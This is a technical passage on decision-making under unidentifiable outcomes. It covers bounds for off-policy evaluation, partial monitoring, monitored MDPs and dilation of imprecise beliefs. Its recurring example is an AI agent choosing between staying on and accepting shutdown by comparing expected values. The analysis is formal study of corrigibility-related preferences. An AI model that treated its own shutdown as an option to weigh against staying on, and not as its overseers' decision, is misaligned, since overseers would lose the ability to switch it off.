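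This range is 0.5 wide, which equals the share of people who did not take the action. A larger sample would estimate the endpoints more precisely but would not bring them closer together. If nobody had taken the action, the range would run from 0 to 1.

As in the shutdown example, an agent whose beliefs fill this range has a preferential gap between the action and a guaranteed 0.55, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

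Comparing two actions is harder still. Suppose that 40 percent of the people who did not take the action succeeded. If nobody took it, the success rate would lie between 0.2 and 0.7, compared with between 0.3 and 0.8 if everyone did. The effect of the action then lies between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the outcome is either success or failure, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. So an agent that makes no assumptions about who took the action, and whose beliefs fill the range, can never rank "everyone takes it" against "nobody does" from such records.

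Some statisticians have thought bounds like these too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed it because the resulting errors were too large. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reports what the data and well-supported assumptions establish. Researchers who want a single number need an additional assumption, which they should defend. This seems right, although an agent that has to act may reasonably want to know which extra assumption would settle its choice.

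### What unobserved confounding adds

If a coin had decided who took the action, the overall rate would be the takers' 0.6. Importance weighting relies on a version of this assumption, that within each recorded situation the choice of action is unrelated to how the person would have fared.

*Unobserved confounding* violates the assumption. For example, doctors may give the drug to patients who look robust without recording how they look. Treated patients then do better than the others would have done if treated, and importance weighting overestimates the drug's value, even if every kind of patient in the records had a good chance of getting it.

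Confounding increases the share of the population whose average outcome can't be determined from the data. Suppose that 90 percent of patients are in situations where half get the drug, and 70 percent of those who get it recover. The other 10 percent are in situations where no doctor prescribes it. Without confounding, the 70 percent recovery rate applies to everyone in the first group, and only the rate for the other 10 percent is unknown. The recovery rate if everyone got the drug is then between 0.63 and 0.73, so the agent prefers the drug to an option with a known recovery rate of 0.55. With unlimited confounding, the agent knows the result only for the 45 percent of patients who got the drug. The range widens to between 0.315 and 0.865, which includes 0.55, so the agent has a gap in its preferences.

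A *sensitivity analysis* falls between these two extremes. It assumes a limit on how strong the hidden factors may be and reports the resulting range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, in which a number Λ caps the factor by which hidden influences can raise or lower the odds of getting the action, so Λ = 1 means there is no confounding.

If half took the action, 60 percent of them succeeded, and Λ is 2, the chance of taking the action could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on the hidden factor. Each taker therefore stands in for between 1.5 and 3 people instead of exactly 2. Successful takers make up 0.3 of the population, so the success rate if everyone took the action is at least 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. Unsuccessful takers make up 0.2, so the failure rate is at least 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and the success rate is at most 0.7.

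| Assumption about who took the action | Success rate if everyone took it | Against a sure 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.8 | Gap |
| Hidden factors at most double or halve the odds | 0.45 to 0.7 | Gap |
| A coin decided | 0.6 | Action preferred |

The log can't determine Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* says policymakers usually choose it based on their prior beliefs, though bounds from another source can help. For a job training study where a lottery decided eligibility, the paper calibrated Λ using bounds derived from the lottery. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone has collected data that resolve the confounding.

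### Narrower bounds from further assumptions

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. But even fairly weak assumptions can narrow an estimate considerably. Manski imagines three clinicians whose separate records put patients' probability of survival under a treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients would all respond alike, the probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6, with the lower limit coming from the widest range.

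An assumption can yield information about an action that nobody has taken. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows this for *monotonicity*, the assumption that more of a treatment never makes anyone worse off. Suppose half of patients get a low dose, on which 40 percent recover, and half get a high dose, on which 80 percent recover. Nobody gets a medium dose. If everyone had, at least 40 percent of the low-dose patients and at most 80 percent of the high-dose patients would have recovered. The overall recovery rate would therefore be between 20 and 90 percent. That range is wide, but without the assumption it would be 0 to 100 percent.

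Another approach assumes that similar situations have similar results. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) require that an action's average result differ between two situations by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the distance between them. They use the log where there is overlap and extrapolate from there.

Suppose a hospital never gives a drug to patients over 70. In the nearest situation where it does give the drug, at a distance of 0.2, the recovery rate is 0.6. With a maximum slope of 0.5, the rate for patients over 70 can differ from this by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. An agent comparing the drug with an alternative whose recovery rate is known to be 0.55 can't tell which is better. If it could justify a maximum slope below 0.25, the lower limit would be above 0.55 and it would prefer the drug.

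A more distant covered situation can be more useful than the nearest one. Suppose 85 percent recover in a covered situation at a distance of 0.4, on the far side. With a slope of 0.5, the rate in the situation of interest must be at least 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. Together, the two covered situations narrow the rate to between 0.65 and 0.7.

Khan and colleagues prove that checking every covered situation and keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives the tightest limits the assumption allows, even with unlimited data. Uncovered situations impose no further restrictions on each other.

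They tested the method on problems where they could check the answer. One used a standard data set on yeast, and each action was a guess about which of four classes an item belonged to. The target policy guessed according to the probabilities from a fitted model, and the behavior policy did the same but never made a guess whose probability was below 5 percent. With samples of 10,000 and a maximum slope of 3, 4 or 5, the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97 to 98 percent of runs. They did so in under 10 percent of runs with a maximum slope of 2, and in none with a maximum slope of 1. The fitted results in covered situations usually changed faster than these two limits allowed, so there were usually no valid bounds. Data can therefore rule out a maximum slope that is too small for the covered situations, but can't show that results change equally slowly elsewhere.

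The other test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site picked its featured article at random from a pool. Khan and colleagues kept only the visits that would have occurred under a policy that never showed the less promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They used this reduced log to evaluate policies that withheld those articles from fewer people. Between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of cases lacked overlap. With a maximum slope of 1, the bounds were 73.5 to 91.5 percent narrower than worst-case bounds. A fitted model used alone overestimated the click rate measured in the full random data, and the bounds corrected for this.

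Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards instead of picking a slope in advance. One of the Yahoo policies was sure to get a click rate of at least 4.5 percent if the maximum slope was no higher than 0.5. Someone who needs that rate can ask whether 0.5 is plausible. An agent with a preference gap can do the same. In the drug example with one covered situation, it can ask whether it has good reason to think the slope is below 0.25.

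### When overlap fails in practice

A common response to poor overlap is to change the question, for example by estimating a drug's effect only among patients who had a reasonable chance both of getting it and of not getting it. That estimate may well be interesting, but it doesn't help a hospital decide about the other patients. Researchers have recently tried to keep the original question.

Susmann and colleagues apply worst-case bounds only to patients without adequate overlap, meaning those whose chance of getting, or of not getting, the treatment was below some threshold, even if it was not zero. This widens the bounds a little but removes the enormous weights. In one set of simulations, the average width of a standard method's 95 percent interval grew from 0.52 with 100 patients to 0.90 with 1,000, because a larger sample is more likely to include a case with a huge weight. The new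 method's intervals shrank from 0.51 to about 0.2. In the smallest samples, the standard method was still better at detecting the effect, doing so in 51 percent of runs, compared with about 34 percent for the new method.

Susmann and colleagues also studied right heart catheterization, as Ben-Michael and colleagues had. Among 5,735 patients, the standard interval for the procedure's effect on survival at 30 days ran from −1 to 1, which excludes no possible effect. Their interval ran from −0.10 to −0.03, so the procedure appears to lower survival. The method works here because very few patients lack overlap, and it assumes that the 72 recorded variables account for all confounding.

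When more of the population lacks overlap, worst-case bounds are too wide and estimates have to rely more on assumptions of smoothness. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) examines pesticide exposure and later high blood pressure among 259 participants in a California study of mothers. Exposures to different pesticides tend to go together. If everyone's exposure to all seven classes of pesticide fell by 20 percent, at least 97 percent of the resulting combinations would still resemble ones in the data, but nearly half would not if only exposure to neonicotinoids fell by that amount.

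A standard analysis suggested that reducing neonicotinoids alone by any amount up to 20 percent would protect against high blood pressure. Koo and colleagues allowed the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance from the region covered by the data. Their intervals for the effect then included zero for every reduction of 5 percent or more. In their simulations, the standard method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value as little as 60 percent of the time, and this did not steadily improve with larger samples.

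Tamano instead uses earlier situations. Suppose a clinic never gives a drug to patients whose blood pressure is above a cutoff today. Among patients who had the same reading last month, some are now above the cutoff and some below, so overlap can hold given last month's reading even though it fails given today's. The method predicts results with a model and corrects the model's errors using weights based on last month's reading. The estimate is unbiased if, among patients with the same earlier reading and the same treatment, the model's error does not depend on today's reading. But the clinic has no results for treated patients above the cutoff, so by the two-worlds argument it can't confirm from its log alone that this assumption holds for them.

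All these methods need the action to have been taken in a similar situation. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) separates actions that are missing from the log only in some situations from *new actions*, which are missing in all of them. Results from other situations can help estimate the value of the first kind, but new actions have no results at all. A related extreme is a behavior policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for rankings fail drastically under such a policy.

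*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other settings to evaluate new actions, much as a hospital might learn about an unfamiliar drug from hospitals that already prescribe it. Suitable logs are often unavailable, and using them requires assuming that outcomes in one setting are a guide to outcomes in another.

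## Outcomes that stay hidden even when the action is taken

An agent learns nothing from trying an action if nobody tells it the result, as with the doctor whose patients go to a distant hospital that never reports back. Learning theorists model such cases as *partial monitoring* games, a framework that dates back to Aldo Rustichini's 1999 work.

### Separate tables for losses and feedback

A partial monitoring game has two tables, each with a row for every action the agent can take and a column for every outcome the environment can produce. The *loss table* lists the agent's loss for each action and outcome, and the *feedback table* lists what the agent sees. The agent knows both tables in advance. In each round, it picks an action while the environment produces an outcome. It then sees only the matching entry in the feedback table, not the outcome or its loss.

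*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a simplified spam filter as an example. The filter can label an email "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, but it gets no feedback on whether the label was right. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the email is spam.

An agent's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds n, the agent's average loss approaches that of the best action. Theorists measure how hard a game is by the lowest expected regret that a strategy can guarantee on even the worst sequence of outcomes.

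### Global and local observability

To find the best action, an agent doesn't need to know what each action costs. It only needs to know the differences. Suppose it can assign a number v to each piece of feedback it might get from each action, so that for every outcome i

the sum over all actions c of v(c, feedback from c under i) = loss of a under i − loss of b under i.

The pair of actions a and b is then *globally observable*. If the agent takes every action some of the time, importance weighting gives it an unbiased estimate of the difference between their losses, even though it never sees its losses. In the spam game, the filter can compare its two labels by counting −1 whenever "don't know" reveals spam and +1 whenever it reveals a legitimate email.

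The agent may still have to take worse actions to get the evidence. We can divide all possible mixes of outcomes into regions according to which action is best. Two actions are *neighbors* if their regions share a border. A pair of neighbors is *locally observable* if the agent can estimate their difference using only feedback from those two actions and any others that are equally good along the border. A game is globally or locally observable if all its neighboring pairs are.

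These conditions sort every game with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proved this classification theorem for most games, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it.

| Class | Condition | Regret over n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | About √n |
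| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to n |

The theorem rules out rates in between, such as n^(3/4), but games with infinitely many outcomes can have them. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) cites a proof by Lattimore that for every exponent p between 1/2 and 1, some such game has a rate of roughly n^p.

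### Why the rates differ

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that the classes differ in how much an agent must lose to get information. The agent has nothing to learn in a trivial game, and in an easy game it can learn from actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose one action is better than another by a small amount ε per round. Detecting this takes roughly 1/ε² observations, and the agent loses about ε on each, so it loses about 1/ε in total by learning. An agent that never learns loses at most εn over n rounds. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, which happens at ε = 1/√n, where both are √n.

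In a hard game, every informative action loses the agent some fixed amount more than the best action does, however small ε is. Learning therefore adds about 1/ε² to the regret. This equals εn when ε is n^(−1/3), which gives a regret of n^(2/3). Bartók and colleagues use this idea to prove that no algorithm can do better. They consider two mixes of outcomes, about n^(−1/3) apart, on either side of a border between two actions. The agent must either take informative actions many times, with the extra loss each time, or risk choosing the wrong side.

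In a hopeless game, two mixes on opposite sides of a border produce the same feedback whatever the agent does. The argument about World A and World B from the last section also applies here, even though the agent can now take every action as often as it likes.

The spam game's class depends on c. When half of all emails are spam, either label has an average loss of 1/2. If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best action, so the filter can learn only by choosing a worse one, and the game is hard. If c is positive but no more than 1/2, "don't know" is a best action when the mix is even, which is when the information is most useful, and the game is easy.

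An agent can learn to act well even if it never observes its losses. Bartók and colleagues describe a vendor who sets a price for each buyer and sees only whether the buyer accepts. If the buyer accepts, the vendor loses the difference between the price and the most the buyer would have paid, which stays hidden. If the buyer refuses, the vendor loses a fixed amount. To compare prices of $1 and $3, the vendor has to know how many buyers would pay $2 but not $3. That requires sometimes charging $2, which may be worse than either price. This makes the game hard, but the vendor can still learn to price well.

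Conversely, a game can be hopeless even when the feedback reveals a good deal. Another of their examples has six outcomes. In order of outcome, the losses from one action are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the losses from the other are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The feedback identifies the first four outcomes but doesn't distinguish the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the first outcome happens in a quarter of rounds, the second in another quarter, and one of the last two in the remaining half. The first action is better by 0.5 per round if the hidden outcome is always the fifth, and worse by 0.5 if it is always the sixth.

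### The shutdown example as a repeated game

The agent deciding whether to stay on or accept shutdown can also play a game of this kind. Its loss is 1 minus the value of the result, so staying on, which is worth 0.55, gives a loss of 0.45.

| Action | Others succeed | Others fail | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 0.45 | 0.45 | Same either way |
| Accept shutdown | 0 | 1 | Same either way |

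The agent can repeat this choice only if someone restarts it after each shutdown. The feedback table also applies only if the restarted agent finds no trace of how the work went. An agent that shuts down for good accepts shutdown in at most one round, so we can learn little about it from growth rates over many rounds.

The loss of staying on minus the loss of shutdown is 0.45 if the others succeed and −0.55 if they fail, which can be written as the pair (0.45, −0.55). Each action produces the same feedback under both outcomes, so any number the agent attaches to that feedback is also the same under both. Adding such numbers always gives a pair with two equal entries, like (0.2, 0.2), and never (0.45, −0.55), so the game is hopeless.

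The agent can still limit its regret. Suppose it accepts shutdown in a fraction q of rounds. Since the feedback never varies, q cannot depend on what the others do.

- If the others always succeed, the agent should always have shut down. It loses 0.45 in each round it stays on, for a regret of 0.45(1 − q) per round.
- If they always fail, it should always have stayed on. Each shutdown costs it an extra 0.55, for a regret of 0.55q per round.

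The two regrets both equal 0.2475 when q = 0.45, and any other q makes one of them larger. Sequences that mix successes and failures cannot raise the regret above 0.2475, because the best fixed action does no better on them than the corresponding average of the two extremes. So the agent gets the best guarantee by accepting shutdown with probability 0.45. The calculation also holds for a single round, so it covers an agent that nobody will restart.

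Background knowledge can reduce this figure without any feedback. If the agent knows that the others succeed between 30 and 80 percent of the time over a long run, it can guarantee a regret of at most 0.125 per round by accepting shutdown half the time. If it knows that they succeed between 60 and 70 percent of the time, shutdown is always better and the regret is zero. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) makes the same point with a game whose feedback reveals nothing. The game is trivial if the agent can rule out the cases where the second action is best, and hopeless if it can't.

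### Paying to find out

We can add a third action, in which the agent accepts shutdown and takes an extra loss of 0.1 to get a report on the work after its restart. Its total loss is 0.1 if the others succeed and 1.1 if they fail. This action is always worse than a plain shutdown, but it reveals the outcome. The agent can count 0.45 for each report of success and −0.55 for each report of failure, which gives exactly the loss difference it needs, so the game is now globally observable.

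*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple test for classifying games with two outcomes. The test lists the actions that are best for some mix of outcomes, in order of their loss under one of the outcomes. The game is hard if two adjacent actions on the list both reveal nothing and some other action reveals the outcome. Here the list contains only plain shutdown and staying on, neither of which reveals anything, so the game is hard and regret grows as n^(2/3).

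If the report were free, the agent would have no reason to choose a plain shutdown. One of its two remaining actions would reveal the outcome, which would make the game easy. The game would then have the same structure as "apple tasting", an example Antos and colleagues discuss, in which a grower can learn whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and then can't sell it.

| After a shutdown, the agent learns | Class | Regret over a million rounds |
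|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hopeless | 247,500 |
| The outcome, for a fee | Hard | About 10,000 |
| The outcome, for free | Easy | About 1,000 |

The last two figures leave out constant factors, which can be large, and describe the worst case, where the two options are almost equally good. If the others succeed 56 percent of the time, the agent needs about 10,000 reports before its estimate is reliably above 55 percent. Those reports cost 1,000 in fees, while wrongly staying on loses only 0.01 per round, so buying them makes sense only if they prevent at least 100,000 rounds of the wrong choice.

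### Monitored decision processes

In partial monitoring, rounds do not affect one another. Many agents instead move through a series of situations, where each action determines which actions are possible later. In the standard model, a *Markov decision process*, the agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It tries to maximize its total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. Ordinary learning algorithms assume that the agent sees every reward.

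In 2024, Simone Parisi and four colleagues introduced *monitored* Markov decision processes, which drop the assumption that the agent always sees its rewards. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, and using it may reduce the agent's total reward. The model assumes that the agent sees either the true reward or a mark meaning "not observed". Hidden rewards still count toward the agent's total. For example, a person may reward a robot for watering plants and then go away for a week. The robot should keep watering them, although nobody is there to tell it how well it is doing.

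Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Two processes are *indistinguishable* if they differ only in the average size of such rewards, because anything the agent could observe is equally likely in both. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, describe three cases. In the examples below, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent never sees the reward for shutdown.

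| Case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Some policy is optimal in every indistinguishable process | Staying on is known to be worth 1 |
| Unsolvable | No policy is optimal in all of them | Staying on is worth 0.55, and a third option is worth 0.2 |
| Hopeless | Every policy is optimal in at least one of them | Staying on is worth 0.55, and shutdown is the only alternative |

Hopeless cases are an extreme kind of unsolvable case. The original shutdown example is hopeless because staying on is optimal if the hidden reward is below 0.55, shutdown is optimal if it is above 0.55, and any mixture of the two is optimal if it is exactly 0.55. The example with a third option is not hopeless, because the agent knows one thing it should not do. The term is broader in partial monitoring, where both examples would count as hopeless.

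### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore by being optimistic. They assume that anything unfamiliar is very rewarding, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this goes wrong. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, which has a small coin at that end and a large coin at the right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

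An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are very valuable and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so its estimate doesn't change, and it goes for the same coin next time. It never pushes the button, because it knows that doing so carries a penalty and it already assumes the best about the coins. The ideal policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button at some point to learn this. Kirschner and colleagues likewise note that optimism does not always keep regret growing more slowly than n in partial monitoring games where that is possible.

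Parisi and colleagues proposed an algorithm that regularly sends the agent to the combination of state and action it has tried least often. The algorithm eventually finds an optimal policy if the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances.

### An algorithm that assumes the worst

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that also covers rewards the agent can never see. Among the processes the agent can't tell apart, the worst is the one where every permanently hidden reward takes its lowest possible value. The algorithm seeks the best policy for that process, called the *minimax-optimal* policy. If no reward is permanently hidden, this is the optimal policy.

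The algorithm estimates each reward as its observed average plus an optimism bonus of β/√N, where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has seen that reward. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the bonus. The algorithm adds similar bonuses for uncertainty about the monitor's penalties and about where actions lead. But for a reward that never appears, N stays at zero and the bonus would never shrink.

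The algorithm assigns a reward the lowest possible value until it has observed that reward at least once, then switches to the average plus the bonus. This pessimism stops the agent from chasing rewards it can't observe, but it may also make the agent avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen by trying them a few more times.

In some episodes, the agent ignores the task and tries to observe rewards it has not seen before. After N failed attempts to observe a reward, the algorithm values another attempt according to the highest probability of success that is consistent with those failures at a chosen confidence level. This probability is 1 − e^(−k/N) for a constant k. With k = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent also gets a bonus for trying things it has rarely tried. In practice, the number of these episodes grows with the logarithm of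 the total number of episodes, so they become rarer but never stop.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and high probability, the agent's policy is close to minimax-optimal at all but a bounded number of time steps. This was the first such bound for monitored processes. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a reward that appears 5 percent of the time can make the bound 20 times as high as one that always appears. They also show that no algorithm could substantially improve on this dependence. An agent cannot quickly tell a rarely visible reward from one that is never visible.

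### How well it worked

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm did significantly better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 small benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five. But these benchmarks contain no permanently hidden rewards, so they mainly test how efficiently the agent explores.

A grid world called Bottleneck tests how the new algorithm handles hidden rewards. The agent gets 1 for reaching a treasure chest, 0.1 for stopping at some gold bars and −10 for stepping on a snake. Some other cells carry a penalty of −10 that the agent can never observe. A button switches the monitor on or off, and each step with the monitor on subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. The algorithm learned to go straight to the chest while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden penalties, even when the monitor, while on, revealed rewards only 5 percent of the time. Giving the agent information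 in advance about how that monitor worked reduced the number of steps it needed by about 30 percent.

The earlier algorithm kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with a random guess about their rewards, and no observation ever corrected that guess. With a pessimistic initial guess, it would eventually reach the same policy as the new algorithm, but more slowly.

In Bottleneck, the hidden rewards were as bad as possible, so the pessimistic assumption was correct. The experiment confirms that the algorithm finds the intended policy, but it can't show how much an agent loses through pessimism when the assumption is wrong. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate that loss with a choice between three paths. One leads to gold bars, another leads to a snake, and the third leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. Because it assumes the worst,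 the agent takes the gold even if the third path leads to the chest.

### What pessimism settles

In the shutdown example, a pessimistic agent sets the hidden reward for shutdown to 0 and stays on. This gives the agent a definite choice, but it has learned nothing about how the others would do the work, so the set of indistinguishable processes is as large as before.

The choice depends on the assumed minimum. If the agent could rule out any value for shutdown below 0.6, it would shut down under the same rule. The choice also depends on whether the agent wants to minimize its worst-case loss or its worst-case regret. Always staying on limits its loss to 0.45, but its regret could also reach 0.45. Accepting shutdown 45 percent of the time limits its regret to 0.2475, but its expected loss could reach about 0.7. Both policies guard against the worst case given the same ignorance, and no feedback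 in this game could favor one over the other.

An agent can also be only partly pessimistic. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained neural networks to predict rewards from the features of a situation, so that an agent could apply what it learned in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. The agent behaved nearly optimally in some formally unsolvable problems, but in other cases it extrapolated wrongly and behaved badly. To make it more cautious, they sampled several reward models and chose a policy based on its average performance under the worst few. Using only the worst model gives the most cautious policy, and using all of them gives ordinary averaging.

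An agent that ranks all its options by their worst case has no preference gap. An agent that ranks them by the unanimity rule, and uses the worst case only to decide what to do when that rule gives no ranking, will act the same way but still have the gap.

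## How imprecise beliefs respond to evidence that says nothing about the question

Premise 4 of the argument for permanence is that rational updating keeps an agent's beliefs as wide as they were at the start. Whether the agent's preference gap lasts depends partly on this premise, which we can test by working out what Bayes' rule does to each probability function in the agent's set.

### The belief that data cannot revise

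We can divide what the agent doesn't know into two parts, V and U. V determines the probabilities of the agent's observations. Once V is given, U makes no further difference to those probabilities. In the shutdown example, V could be whether the agent's colleagues are careful or careless, which affects what they do while the agent is running. U is whether they would do a good job of completing the work after the agent shut down.

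For any probability function, p(V and U) = p(V) × p(U | V). Since the data D depend only on V, Bayes' rule gives

p(V and U | D) = p(D | V) × p(V) × p(U | V) / p(D) = p(V | D) × p(U | V).

The data turn p(V) into p(V | D), but p(U | V) comes out as it went in. Adding up over the possible values of V gives the new probability for U:

p(U | D) = sum over V of p(V | D) × p(U | V).

The agent may become certain that its colleagues are careful, but it will never revise its opinion of how well careful colleagues would do after a shutdown.

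If U is independent of V under every function in the set, then p(U | V) = p(U), and the formula reduces to p(U | D) = p(U). A span from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore stays the same (unless the agent drops a function that gave the data probability zero), and the gap between shutdown and a sure 0.55 lasts as long as the agent runs. For such an agent, premise 4 follows from Bayes' rule.

The same formula shows that premise 2 depends partly on the agent's own beliefs. If the agent thinks careful colleagues are more likely to succeed, then "success" and "failure" are not observationally equivalent, even though "careful colleagues who would succeed" and "careful colleagues who would fail" always are.

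### When the two parts are linked

Suppose every function in the agent's set gives a probability of 0.5 to the colleagues being careful. The agent's probabilities for success run from 0.6 to 0.9 if they are careful and from 0 to 0.7 if they are careless, and the set contains every combination of these. The overall probability of success therefore runs from 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, which is the usual starting span. The last row of the table shows what happens when the agent finds out for certain which kind of colleagues it has.

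| Agent's view of careful colleagues | Span at first | If they are careful | If they are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No different from careless ones | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Better by 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Better and more predictable | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.7 |

In the middle row, the span moves without changing its width, and the gap remains either way. In the last row, the span narrows or widens depending on what the agent learns. Learning that the colleagues are careful closes the gap, because the lower limit is then 0.6, which is above 0.55. The agent doesn't need to be certain that they are careful. If it gives "careful" a probability of q, the lower limit is 0.6q, which is above 0.55 when q is above about 0.92. But no further evidence about V could make the span narrower than 0.3.

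The average width after learning is 0.5 in every row, the same as at the start. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, proves a general version of this. In Lim's example, a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing green ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent may then get a signal, which has a probability of 1/2 if the ball drawn is red and 3/4 if it is not. If the signal comes, the probability of "not red" rises to 3/4, and the range for green widens to between 0 and 3/4. If it does not come, the range narrows to between 0 and 1/2. The signal has an overall probability of 2/3, so the average upper limit is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

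Lim's result covers sets of probability functions that agree on the probability of each signal and whose beliefs conditional on V can vary independently of each other. An agent with such a set may get news that narrows its span, but it cannot expect the span to narrow on average.

### Dilation

Evidence can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and after a shutdown the work will go well if the coin landed heads and badly if tails. Every function gives success a probability of 0.5, so the agent prefers staying on, which is worth 0.55. A lamp indicates how the coin landed, but the agent doesn't know whether it lights for heads or for tails. The agent's probabilities that it lights for heads run from 0.1 to 0.9.

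The agent sees that the lamp is lit. A function that gave "lights for heads" a probability of w now gives success a probability of w, so the span for success runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the agent has a gap. If the lamp had been dark, the function would have given success a probability of 1 − w, and the span would have been the same. The agent could have known before looking that it would end up with a gap either way.

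In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied when this happens. *Dilation* means that every possible result of an observation widens the span. The formula for p(U | D) explains the example. Before the agent looks, each function's probability for success is 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w), which is 0.5 for any w. The link between the lamp and the coin was already imprecise, but the imprecision canceled out in the average. Lim's result does not apply, because a single number, w, fixes both conditional beliefs. More data may not help, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) showed that dilation also appears asymptotically in certain models with sets of beliefs.

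Some philosophers treat dilation as an objection to imprecise beliefs, because it can make an agent avoid free information. Suppose staying on were worth 0.45. Before looking at the lamp, an agent that ranks options by their worst case would choose shutdown, which is worth 0.5. After looking, it would switch to staying on, because the worst case for shutdown would then be 0.1. Given its beliefs before looking, the agent would do better not to look. This is awkward for the worst-case rule, but the wider span seems reasonable, since someone who doesn't know how the lamp works doesn't know what a lit lamp means. If the agent knew that the lamp had no connection to the coin, the span would not widen.

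### How econometricians handle it

Econometricians meet the same problem in *set-identified* models, where many values of a parameter fit the data equally well. Giacomini and Kitagawa derive the formula above for these models in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (2020). They call the belief about V "revisable" and the belief about U given V "unrevisable".

In the earlier trial, the harmed share h could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Even after unlimited data, someone who spreads their belief evenly over that range will still expect h to be 0.15 and still be 90 percent sure that it lies between 0.015 and 0.285. Nothing in the data supports that narrower range over the full one, although it looks like a finding. With a harm penalty of 1, treatment has a net value of 0.2 − h, so this person expects a gain of 0.05 and treats. Someone who expects h to be 0.25 does not treat, and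 no amount of further data will bring the two to agree.

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single starting belief about V but allow every belief about U given V that stays within the identified set. They report the lowest and highest probabilities that result. A lower limit of 60 percent means the probability is at least 60 percent whichever unrevisable belief one picks. They prove that the range of expected values converges on the identified set as data accumulate, provided the identified set has no holes. When they applied the method to the effects of monetary policy, all of their 90 percent regions included zero. Some of the usual assumptions added so little information that conclusions from a single starting belief depended largely on the part of that belief that no data could revise.

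They take no position on whether a researcher ought to use one starting belief or many. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, add that both extremes can misrepresent what a researcher knows, and propose sets in between. The agent with a span of 0.3 to 0.8 holds such a set. It has ruled out some values that are consistent with the data, and it must have excluded them in its starting beliefs, because Bayes' rule could not have ruled them out later.

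### Belief inertia

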